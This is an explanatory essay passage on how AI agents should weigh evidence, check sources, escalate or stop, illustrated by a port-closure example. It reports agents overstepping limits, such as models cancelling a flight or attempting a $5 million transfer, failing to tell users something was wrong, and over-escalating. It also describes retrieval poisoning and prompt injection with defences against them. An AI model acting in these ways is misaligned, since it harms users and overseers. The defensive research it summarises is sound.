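Deciding after the check: Σₑ P(*e*) × max over *a* of Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) U(*a*, *s*)

The *value of information* is the second quantity minus the first. It can't be negative, because an agent that has seen the result can still choose the action it would have chosen without it. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the result.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967 in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also sketched a similar proof in an unpublished note.

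*The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) sets out the proof's assumptions. The check must not alter what it is checking, as lighting your only match to see whether it is dry would. The agent must also update correctly on the result and then choose the best action. An agent that believes whatever it finds does not update correctly, and may do better not to search at all. The result doesn't have to be certain, though, since *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the proof to agents that use Jeffrey's rule.

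### Imperfect, slow and copied checks

Suppose the person who answers the phone is right only 90 per cent of the time. If they say "open", the agent's credence in a closure falls to about 4.5 per cent and it keeps the booking. If they say "closed", its credence rises to 79 per cent and it reroutes. The call is worth about €733, roughly half as much as a perfect one. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, the call is worth nothing, because hearing "open" would lower the agent's credence only to 15 per cent and it would reroute whatever they said. At these costs, any check that is right less than about 79 per cent of the time is useless.

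A slow check loses value because the agent's options get worse while it waits. An answer that comes after the ship has sailed is useless. But if the answer is certain to be correct and the agent can still reroute when the answer arrives, waiting is worthwhile as long as the late detour costs less than about €6,400, because the company will probably not need the detour.

A web page that copies the driver's post is also worthless as a check. If the agent mistakes the copy for an independent report, its credence rises to 77 per cent and a perfect check seems to be worth only €458. The agent would then turn down a real check that costs €500 and is worth €1,407, even though that check could expose the mistake.

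### Options between acting and refusing

Besides checking, an agent can ask the user, insure against a loss, take a step it can undo, or escalate.

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), the instructions for writing questions tell the model to ask only about the user's intent, not about data that its tools can retrieve. The customer probably doesn't know whether the port will close, but she may be the only person who knows that the cargo can wait two days. If it can, and a missed ship would therefore cost her only €1,500, rerouting is never worthwhile.

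*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark, Ask2Decide, that values a hidden fact by regret, meaning how much worse the agent's plan could turn out without it. A good agent asks for the few facts that would change its decision. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also subtract the effort of answering a question from its expected benefit. They propose this to replace fixed confidence thresholds, which designers have to retune for each task.

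If nobody answers the phone, the agent might reserve a place on the next day's ship as a backup. If this costs €300 and reduces the loss from a closure to €5,000, the expected cost is about €1,781, a little less than that of rerouting.

The agent could also send the lorry along the road that both routes share and choose between them at the junction, by which time the gate should have opened. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting can itself produce information when a user can correct the result. For example, if the agent shows the dispatcher a draft of the new route and she knows the port is open, she will say so. This works only if her correction arrives before the change becomes permanent.

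### Irreversible steps

Suppose the agent can reroute the shipment tonight and switch back for €100 if the port turns out to be open. Rerouting immediately then costs €2,000 if the port closes and €100 if it doesn't, or €663 on average, so the agent has no reason to phone first. If the detour is non-refundable, rerouting immediately costs €2,000 and phoning first saves €1,307. The agent gains from waiting when acting now would stop it from using what it learns later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*.

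Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the last slot at the distant port will be taken at ten tonight, an agent that waits until morning has committed the shipment to the first port, so an instruction to do nothing when in doubt would be a mistake here.

### The price of escalating

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a threshold for when an agent should pass a decision to a person. If the person's time costs *c* and a mistake costs *w*, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − *c*/*w*. If a mistake costs four times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 75 per cent. This is the same rule as for the detour, except that the precaution here is asking a person. The rule assumes that the person always decides correctly, but a dispatcher who has read only the same forum post may not.

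Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure about each of 100 routine bookings. A mistake costs €400, and the dispatcher's time costs €20 per booking. Escalating all of them costs €2,000 and prevents about one €400 mistake. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) counts the same kind of waste in content moderation, where sending a correct decision to a reviewer costs money and prevents no mistake. The dispatcher may also stop reading carefully after approving dozens of correct bookings in a row. An agent told to distrust its memory and escalate whenever the memory matters, like those in Kwon's experiment, would add to the expense and to this risk with every such decision.

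An agent can also hand a task to a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as a problem of when to stop. At each step, the agent either hands over the task or continues and learns more about whether it is likely to succeed.

### When reliability has no single number

The credence of 30 per cent came from several years of checked posts. Suppose instead that nobody has checked them, and the agent knows only that the driver's likelihood ratio is between 1, if he is guessing, and 16. Starting from 5 per cent, its credence in a closure could then be anywhere from 5 to 46 per cent, a range philosophers call an *imprecise probability*. The range includes the 10 per cent threshold, so the agent can't decide from it alone whether to reroute. The table shows the costs in euros.

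| Option | If the port opens | If it closes | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the booking | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 9,143 |
| Reroute | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Phone, then decide | 100 | 2,100 | 200 | 1,014 |

Leaving the phone call aside, the agent could average over the range. If it gives the two ends equal weight, its credence is 25 per cent and it reroutes. If it gives 90 per cent of the weight to the possibility that the driver is guessing, its credence is 9 per cent and it keeps the booking. The decision then depends on weights the agent has no evidence for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Mark Kaplan's charge of "false precision" against people who insist on a single number. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives the example of a coin whose probability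 of landing heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. Which of six bets on it is best changes twice within that range, so picking a probability arbitrarily amounts to picking a bet arbitrarily.

Under *maximin*, an agent ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means rerouting, even if the chance of a closure were one in a million. Maximin also rules out the phone call, because paying €2,100 is worse than paying €2,000.

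*Gamma-maximin* compares each option's worst expected cost within the range, which is €9,143 for keeping the booking and €2,000 for rerouting, so it also recommends rerouting. Unlike maximin, it takes account of evidence that narrows the range, but its recommendation depends only on the most pessimistic credence. If the range were 1 to 11 per cent, it would still recommend rerouting, although keeping the booking would have the lower expected cost over nearly all of that range.

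An agent using gamma-maximin can also pass up a certain gain. Suppose it is offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and the other does the reverse. If the agent judges each bet separately, it declines both because each has a worst-case expected result of minus 10, although accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. The philosopher Adam Elga used this example to argue that credences should always be precise. Critics replied that some rules for imprecise credences forbid declining both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this.

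A more cautious rule, *maximality*, excludes an option only if some other option is better at every credence in the range. Between keeping the booking and rerouting, it excludes neither. Most of the disagreement between the rules disappears once the agent considers the phone call, because phoning has a lower expected cost than either alternative at every credence between 5 and 46 per cent. Averaging, gamma-maximin and maximality therefore all recommend it. An agent that can't determine a source's reliability precisely should look for a check that is worth making at every credence in the range.

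Even a free check can do harm when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose the agent's credence in a closure is exactly 5 per cent. It can look at a warning light that the port uses to announce closures, but it has no idea whether the light is wired backwards. If the light shows "closed", the port will certainly close if the wiring is right and certainly stay open if it is wrong, so the agent's credence spreads to the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. The same happens if the light shows "open". Philosophers call this *dilation*. An agent using gamma-maximin would then reroute for €2,000 whatever the light showed, even though keeping the booking had an expected cost of only €1,000 before it looked. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise credences under the plausible decision rules now available.

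### Whether to act only on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, argue that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. They point to how people criticise one another. A junior cook who takes a cake out of the oven without knowing whether it is done has made a mistake, even if it is done. Someone who sells a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery for a cent because "I will lose" is reasoning absurdly, although she is almost certainly right.

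A defender of credences can also explain why a cent is too little for the lottery ticket, since with a $5,000 prize the ticket is worth about 50 cents. But Hawthorne and Stanley also describe someone who is offered more than a ticket is worth and accepts because "I will lose". That is a bad reason, even though the sale is sensible. An agent that reroutes because "the port will be closed" is in the same position, and the practical harm is that it skips the phone call as a result of reasoning this way.

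The obvious objection to the knowledge principle is that people often have to act without knowing. A driver at a fork in the road may think the restaurant is probably on the left, and it would be silly for her to stay where she is. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that she can act on something she does know, either the probability or the facts behind it, such as that three of the five people she asked pointed left. Likewise, the port agent doesn't know that the port will close, but it knows that a driver wrote this. On this reading, the knowledge principle recommends the same actions as the calculation with credences.

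The two views differ over claims the agent does know. Hawthorne and Stanley give known claims a probability of 1, which breaks Cromwell's rule and makes any further check worthless. They suggest that someone who knows she turned off the coffee pot ought not to go back and check, even if she feels anxious. But an agent can't tell from its own grounds which claims it knows. They say a person who had every reason to think she knew has an excuse if she was wrong, but that excuse doesn't recover a lost shipment. An agent should therefore keep to Cromwell's rule.

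Philosophers also dispute whether the stakes affect what a person knows. Suppose two companies read the same notice, which makes it 99 per cent probable that the port will be open. A closure would cost one company €20,000 and the other €1 million. Their expected losses are €200 and €10,000, so only the second should take a €2,000 detour. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* that if someone knows a claim, it is warranted enough to justify them in doing anything it supports. This implies that the second company doesn't know that the port will be open, while the first may know it on the same evidence.

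On the traditional view, either both companies know or neither does, and the stakes affect only what they should do. *Contextualists* hold instead that the meaning of "know" depends on the situation of the person using the word. Hawthorne and Stanley agree with Fantl and McGrath that the relevant stakes are those of the person who has to act, but think Fantl and McGrath reverse the explanation. In Hawthorne and Stanley's view, putting off an urgent trip to the bank until Saturday is irrational because one doesn't know that it will be open then.

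An agent can leave this dispute open if it stores credences and compares them with a threshold set for each decision. Labelling claims as "known" would be riskier, because the agent might apply the label when deciding about a cheap shipment and later rely on it for an expensive one. Claims that each earn the label may also be much less likely to all be true. If ten independent claims each pass a cut-off with a credence of 95 per cent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

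### When language-model agents ask, check or stop

Language models differ widely in how readily they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models real cases, such as loan applications and hotel bookings, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick did so when it was 92 per cent. The researchers estimated that two other models would escalate more than half the time even if the stated accuracy were 100 per cent. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models hadn't been told how bad a mistake would be compared with escalating. But a designer who doesn't specify this will get the model's default threshold.

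The researchers then told two models that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only if it is more than 75 per cent sure it is right. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
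| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

After further training on worked examples, Qwen chose correctly almost every time, including on a type of case it had not trained on. It learned from the examples to read the accuracy from the prompt and multiply the error rate by the loss an error would cause. Ordinary code can also do this, and getting a trustworthy probability is harder. When the researchers left the accuracy out of the prompt, the trained model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

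Models also differ in how often they ask for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a task in which a helper tells the model which piece to place, and some pieces are easy to confuse. GPT-5 asked by far the most. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show that they were choosing the right moments. The models asked more when they were less certain, but their uncertainty only weakly predicted mistakes.

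*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of when agents should stop. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task is identical except for one change, such as a missing detail or a failed tool, that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, scores zero on pairs because it gets one task in each pair wrong.

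Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. On average, the models completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done and correctly stopped on 59.1 per cent of the others. The 59.1 per cent figure somewhat overstates the danger, because in a further 17.8 per cent of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took no harmful action but failed to tell the user that anything was wrong. Language models generated the tasks, each model attempted each task only once, and several of the companies have since released newer models.

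Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, and agents got an average of 28 per cent of pairs correct. In one such task, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a document. The file's own data gives the version as 2024, but the official register lists 2025. In 74 per cent of the failures where the reason to stop emerged only during the task, agents had already seen it in a tool's output and carried on, so more searching would not have helped.

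Models were also no more careful when a task involved actions that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They refused or asked in 63 per cent of those tasks, and in 62 per cent of tasks that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

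## Checks that limit the damage from wrong inputs

A single false document is often enough to put a false conclusion into an agent's report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and write documents supporting it. They added these documents to the material that two open-source research agents could retrieve, and ran each agent on three models. No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7 per cent did when one was added. Adding more made little difference, and the average never rose above 61 per cent.

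These figures measure what happens once a false document is within an agent's reach, not how often that happens. They are still troubling because models could detect the falsehoods when asked to check. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all classified as misleading, yet agents in the middle of a long task often used them anyway. Designers therefore have to build checking into the agent's process.

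### Filtering and ranking sources

The easiest check to run comes before the model reads anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a program that fetches three times as many documents as the model will read. The program multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed reliability value for that type of source, then passes on the documents with the highest scores. The value is 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. These values are assumptions about health information rather than estimates from data.

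Suppose the agent asks whether the port will close tomorrow. The driver's post has a similarity of 0.9 to this question and a score of 0.36. The port authority's page of normal opening hours has a similarity of 0.5 and a score of 0.45, so it ranks first even though it contains nothing about tomorrow. The method assumes that a document's type shows how reliable it is on the question at hand, so it misses errors in official sources and can discard true news that only a driver has posted.

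Ranking a false document lower in the search results protects the model only if the document drops out of the set that the model reads. When Zhu and colleagues placed false documents at the front of the results, 66.2 per cent of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 64.5 per cent when the documents were at the back.

The filter also needs to identify the type of source from something the document's writer can't control. False documents styled as research papers misled the agents in 61 per cent of reports, compared with 37.5 per cent for those styled as social media posts. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the figure from 46.2 to 61 per cent. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, the same change raised it from 8 to 54 per cent. A filter that judged documents by their appearance would let through the most persuasive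 fakes, so it is safer to look up a supposed paper in the journal's own index.

A system can adjust its reliability ratings with use instead of fixing them in advance. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that scores the documents behind each answer and updates its ratings of their sources. It can learn which sources are accurate only if the scores depend on something besides its own answers. Otherwise it makes the same mistake as Roxanne, who judges her petrol gauge reliable from the gauge's own readings. The system also chooses sources in proportion to how useful they have been, so a good source that starts badly will get few chances to recover.

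### Answering from each document separately

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved documents. If it reads ten documents together, one of them can affect how it treats the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which avoids this by having the model answer from each document separately, or abstain if a document doesn't help. For multiple-choice questions, a program then counts the answers and picks the most common one.

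Voting makes it possible to prove how much interference the result can withstand. Suppose ten documents produce 7 votes for answer A, 2 for B and 1 abstention. An attacker who can replace one document does the most damage by swapping one that supports A for one that supports B, which reduces A's lead by two.

| Documents replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Abstentions | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
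| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | B |

An attacker can therefore replace any two documents without changing the result, whatever the new documents contain, because each gets only one vote. Replacing three can change it. Xiang and colleagues mainly analyse attackers who insert documents, which pushes the lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. A is then safe if its lead among the remaining original documents is greater than the number inserted.

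Answers in free text are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that occur in enough of them, and asks the model to answer again from the keywords alone. Without an attack, this version correctly answered 71 per cent of the open questions in one test set using Mistral-7B, a small model, while ordinary retrieval answered 69 per cent. For 38 per cent of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the ten documents. When they inserted a false passage, ordinary retrieval fell to 16 per cent accuracy and RobustRAG scored 72 per cent.

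The method took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Its biographies were also worse, scoring 64.8 out of 100 instead of 78.4, because keywords lose detail. It can't combine facts from different documents, so it would have trouble determining which of two ports closes later if each port's hours were on a separate page.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the winning answer is true. Suppose A is a closing time of 18:00, which seven of the ten pages copied from an outdated timetable, and B is the correct time. 18:00 wins the vote, and the guarantee now protects the mistake. Even if the owners of two of the seven pages corrected them, 18:00 would still win by five votes to four. Answering from each page separately prevents the pages from influencing one another inside the model, but these pages already shared an error when the agent fetched them. Giving one vote to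 each evidence root instead of each page would help if the agent can trace the copying.

Voting also works badly for news. If nine pages give the port's usual Wednesday hours and one is a new notice of closure, the notice is outvoted nine to one. The model can prevent this by abstaining on pages that have no information about this particular Wednesday, but it has to recognize which pages those are.

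### Keeping the largest consistent set

A later method, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), uses a separate answer from each document to choose which documents the model should read together. A second, smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, and the main model writes its final answer from the full text of that set. If two sets are equally large, the program prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 agree and so do 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3.

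The model's long answers are much better because it gets whole documents instead of keywords. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, before and after an attacker took over the highest-ranked one. Scores for short answers are the percentage correct, and scores for biographies are another model's ratings out of 100.

| Method | Short answers, no attack | Short answers, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
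|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77 | 49 | 81.0 | 65.6 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 61.2 | 60.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 80.1 | 77.9 |

In these tests the attackers planted instructions in the documents, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements. All the models they tested are small or now old, and the models answered single questions rather than carrying out long research tasks.

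The mathematical guarantee applies only when there are many documents, attackers control at most a fifth of them, and the smaller model rarely misjudges a contradiction. If the smaller model never made a mistake, the method would work as long as attackers controlled fewer than half of the documents.

Finding the largest consistent set becomes slow with many documents, so another version draws small samples, favouring higher-ranked documents, and compares the resulting answers. This works well only if rank reflects reliability. With Mistral-7B and fifty documents, accuracy on short answers was 72 per cent both without an attack and when the attacker controlled the lowest-ranked document, but it fell to 54 per cent when the attacker controlled the highest-ranked one. Both versions are also vulnerable to copied errors, because seven copies of an old timetable would all agree with one another.

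### Fact-checking what the agent retrieves

Counting documents can't reveal an error that most of them share, so the agent needs evidence from elsewhere. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) proposes that agents use automated fact-checking as a defence. The agent first chooses which claims to check, then searches for evidence about each claim and its source, decides what to believe, and explains the decision to the user. To choose the claims, it can use the value of information and check only those that could change what it does.

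Schlichtkrull tested how well models use the results of such a check. In 60 invented scenarios, a research agent found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. In some runs, the model also saw a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The table shows how often four of the 19 models passed the document on.

| Model | No check | Refutation | Note about the source | Both |
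|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The note about the source worked better than the refutation for all four. In Learn2Discern, models took almost no account of a news site's reliability, but they had only the site's name. Schlichtkrull explained what was wrong with the source, which may explain the different result.

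Schlichtkrull tested 2025 models and supplied ideal refutations and notes in advance, so the results don't show whether a fact-checking system could have produced them. He puts the accuracy of the best such systems at 60 to 65 per cent on real-world claims. All 60 documents were misleading, so the test can't measure how often a critical note would make a model reject a good document. Other experiments with warnings suggest that this is a real risk.

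With the costs in the port example, a yes-or-no check has to be right about 79 per cent of the time before it can change the agent's decision, so a fact-checker that was right 65 per cent of the time would be useless there. The fact-checker might do better on old rumours, because misleading claims often recur and the agent can look them up in a database of published fact-checks. A claim about tomorrow's closure is probably too new to be in one. Charity appeals after a disaster have the same problem, because people want to give before anyone has investigated the charity. Without a check, the models in Schlichtkrull's test relayed nearly every fake appeal.

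Zhu and colleagues tried checks that the agent had to carry out itself. Before the research, they added an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until better evidence confirmed it. After the research, a second agent with a search tool checked the finished report claim by claim. They tested both on DeerFlow, one of the two open-source agents, with each of the three models. These are the ranges across the models:

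| Check | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the two checks worked best for two of the three models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the figure was 62 per cent, higher than with either check alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second agent sometimes found the false document again and accepted it, since both agents searched the same material. A fact-checker should therefore search somewhere else, or at least exclude the document it is checking and any copies.

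*DeepFact* (2026) describes a more thorough checking agent. It searches broadly for relevant documents and asks narrow questions to extract details. If the evidence is insufficient and its budget allows, it searches again before giving a verdict. This takes a lot of resources for a long report, so a lighter version checks related claims together and reuses the evidence.

The timing of a check also matters. When Zhu's agents received the false document before they began their research, 40.5 per cent of their reports adopted its conclusion. When they received it just before writing the report, 85.5 per cent did, probably because no later research could contradict it. An agent should check claims as they enter its notes and be especially careful with anything it finds shortly before writing.

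### Reconciling documents with the model's own knowledge

A model can also compare documents with what it learned in training. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) first prompts the model to write down relevant information from its training, or nothing if it has no reliable information. The method labels this passage as the model's own memory and adds it to the retrieved documents. The model then groups the passages that agree, discards irrelevant ones, proposes an answer for each group and chooses the answer with the most reliable support.

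In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from memory that Zachary Levi plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. When four documents named Jason Lee instead, the model correctly changed its answer.

An agent can't safely default to either its memory or retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions and found that roughly 70 per cent of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. Claude's answers with and without the documents conflicted on 19.2 per cent of the questions. In those conflicts, the answer from memory was right 47.4 per cent of the time and the answer from retrieval 52.6 per cent. Claude's overall accuracy was 54.5 per cent from memory, 55.5 per cent with ordinary retrieval and 61.7 per cent with Astute RAG, with which it chose correctly in about 80 per cent of the conflicts. Astute RAG added less than 5 per cent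 to the text the model had to process.

The method relies on the model's memory as a useful second source, so it fails when that memory is out of date. The model may then group its memory with an equally old port guide that contradicts a new notice giving the correct hours.

Wang and colleagues did not test outdated memories separately, but Shen and colleagues later tried Astute RAG on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events. Without any attack, Mistral-7B scored 43 per cent with Astute RAG and 64 per cent with ordinary retrieval. GPT-4o-mini scored 60 per cent with Astute RAG and 77 per cent with ordinary retrieval. Llama 3.2 3B did slightly better with Astute RAG.

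Outdated memories could explain Mistral's result, since the model scored the same with both methods on Natural Questions, an older set of general questions. They explain GPT-4o-mini's result less convincingly, because it also lost more than 7 points on that set. Astute RAG is demanding for a model, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may work less well with weaker ones.

An agent can reduce the problem by considering how recently a fact could have changed. The model's memory is good evidence about which country a port is in and weaker evidence about its opening hours. It is no evidence about an unplanned closure tomorrow, so the model should leave its own passage blank for that question.

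### Training models to respond to credibility

Designers can also train a model to give more weight to credible documents. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), an early attempt, trained models to use credibility labels when answering. Its roughly 15,000 training examples labeled each document or sentence as high, medium or low credibility and included explanations of how to use the labels.

The labels had a serious weakness in that they measured only relevance. A search program assigned them by how closely each text matched the question. The driver's post is highly relevant to whether the port will close tomorrow, and would be just as relevant if he had made it up. A model could learn to follow such labels perfectly without getting any better at recognising a reliable source.

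More recent training has had narrower aims. The fine-tuning that Schuster and colleagues published in 2026 made a small model less responsive to repetition, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one to use a stated accuracy when deciding whether to escalate. Both improved how the model used information in its input but did not supply that information, so an agent still needs track records or other outside evidence to produce the labels. The labels also have to come from the agent's own software, because anyone can write "high credibility" at the top of a web page.

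### False information and planted instructions

An agent needs different protection against false claims than against instructions planted in documents, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. Schlichtkrull compares two advertisements for £100 airline tickets. One contains an instruction to ignore the seller's competitors, even cheaper ones, and the other promises a 90 per cent refund after three days.

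The agent should disregard the first seller's instruction even if the tickets are good, because a seller has no right to direct a customer's agent. The second advertisement contains a promise but no instruction. Buying the ticket may be a good choice if the promise is true, but the customer loses money if it is false. Software that looks for hidden commands will not flag this advertisement, and only evidence about the seller can show whether to believe it. Fact-checking cannot catch instructions, because they are neither true nor false. Separate answering gives some protection against both instructions and false promises, because it limits the influence of each document whatever it contains.

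OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules about planted instructions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, give tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority, such as the user, has told it to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes the same approach to documents, search results and tool outputs. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not simply obey them.

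These rules determine whose orders an agent should follow, and the agent can often apply them without knowing whether a document is true. They are less help in deciding what to believe. Anthropic's constitution calls for judgement about reliability, and suggests that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. It doesn't specify how much weight to give either.

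Suppose the agent finds a web page that reads "All lorries must use the northern port tomorrow". Under either company's rules, that sentence doesn't count as an order to reroute the shipment. But if the port authority wrote it, it is strong evidence that the usual port won't accept lorries, and the agent may reroute for that reason. If an unknown forum user wrote it, the agent should weigh it as it would the driver's post.

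## When the agent's own judgement may be wrong

The agent's judgement that the driver's post has a likelihood ratio of 8 may be wrong. Suppose a review of the agent's files finds that three in ten of its forum ratings are worthless. On the forums with worthless ratings, users write "closed" on 10 per cent of evenings whatever happens the next day. The review should change the agent's credence in a closure even though it contains no news about the port.

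There is now a 70 per cent chance that the forum is as informative as the agent thought and a 30 per cent chance that it is uninformative. The probability that a user writes "closed" before a closure is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.59. The probability that a user writes it before an open day is 0.1 whether or not the forum is informative. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 5.9, and the agent's credence in a closure falls from 30 to 24 per cent.

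A shortcut is to average the two possible answers, 30 per cent if the forum is informative and 5 per cent if it isn't. Weighting them 70 and 30 per cent gives 22 per cent, which is slightly too low because the post is itself weak evidence that the forum is informative. Users of an informative forum write "closed" a little more often overall.

### Two responses to higher-order evidence

The review is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well the agent has judged its evidence. The driver's post is *first-order evidence* because it bears directly on the port. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an agent that reads a software library's code and correctly works out that attackers could exploit it. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't point to any mistake. The agent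 has no way of knowing that the warning is wrong this time.

Many philosophers think the warning should lower the agent's confidence in its conclusion. Otherwise the agent could reason that the evaluator must be wrong because the library is vulnerable, and dismiss every future warning the same way. This would be bootstrapping, the mistake Roxanne made with her petrol gauge.

Others think that the agent may keep a well-founded belief, because the code shows the flaw whatever the evaluator thinks. Michael Titelbaum argues that the agent should reject the mistaken judgement that its reasoning was bad. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the code can justify the agent's conclusion while the warning justifies the agent in thinking that the conclusion is unjustified.

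The port correction follows the first view. This seems right for a forum post, since the agent has only statistics about the forum and the review casts doubt on them. The second view is more attractive when the first-order evidence is a proof or a piece of code, but in those cases the agent can often recheck the steps, or have someone else do so, instead of deciding how much to trust the warning.

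Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, compared similar responses in a simulation. Communities of 64 agents tried to work out which of two options was slightly better, and shared their results. The agents knew what fraction of members reported unreliably, but not which members. Some communities ignored this information and others discounted every report. Choosing between these strategies involved a trade-off between reaching the right consensus and reaching it quickly. The discounting was cruder than the port correction, because agents set their confidence in each report to the fraction of reliable members.

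### Where doubts about doubts stop

The review may also contain mistakes, and so may any check of it. Doubting the review can restore confidence, since the reviewer may have been too harsh, although David Hume argued that each new doubt should reduce confidence a little more until none is left. If the agent thinks the true share of worthless ratings is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent, the average is still 30 per cent and the likelihood ratio is still 5.9. Another layer of doubt changes the estimate only if the agent has some reason to think the estimate was too high or too low.

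This doesn't show that the estimate is right. The agent still relies on some judgements it hasn't checked, as we would expect from the problem of the criterion. In practice, it can stop questioning them when further doubt wouldn't change its decision. Its credence in a closure would fall below the 10 per cent threshold for rerouting only if it were more than 84 per cent sure that the forum was uninformative, so it needn't work out whether the right figure is 25 or 40 per cent. It can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on how it rated the forum, for example by having someone phone the port authority.

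### Keeping a conclusion that seems unjustified

*Epistemic akrasia* is the state of believing a claim while also believing that you aren't justified in believing it. An AI agent could be in this state if one process determined which conclusions it kept and another assessed its reasoning. A designer can prevent this with a rule that makes the agent drop any conclusion it judges unjustified.

There is a good argument for the veto. Suppose an evaluator warns an agent about 1,000 conclusions and is right about 900 of them. Agolli gives the agent one point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, takes one away for keeping an ill-founded one, and gives nothing for dropping either. An agent that ignores the warnings scores minus 800, while one that always defers scores zero. Lasonen-Aarnio makes a similar argument about people. Resisting only the misleading warnings would be better still, but a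 person would then have to be sensitive to mistakes she had failed to notice.

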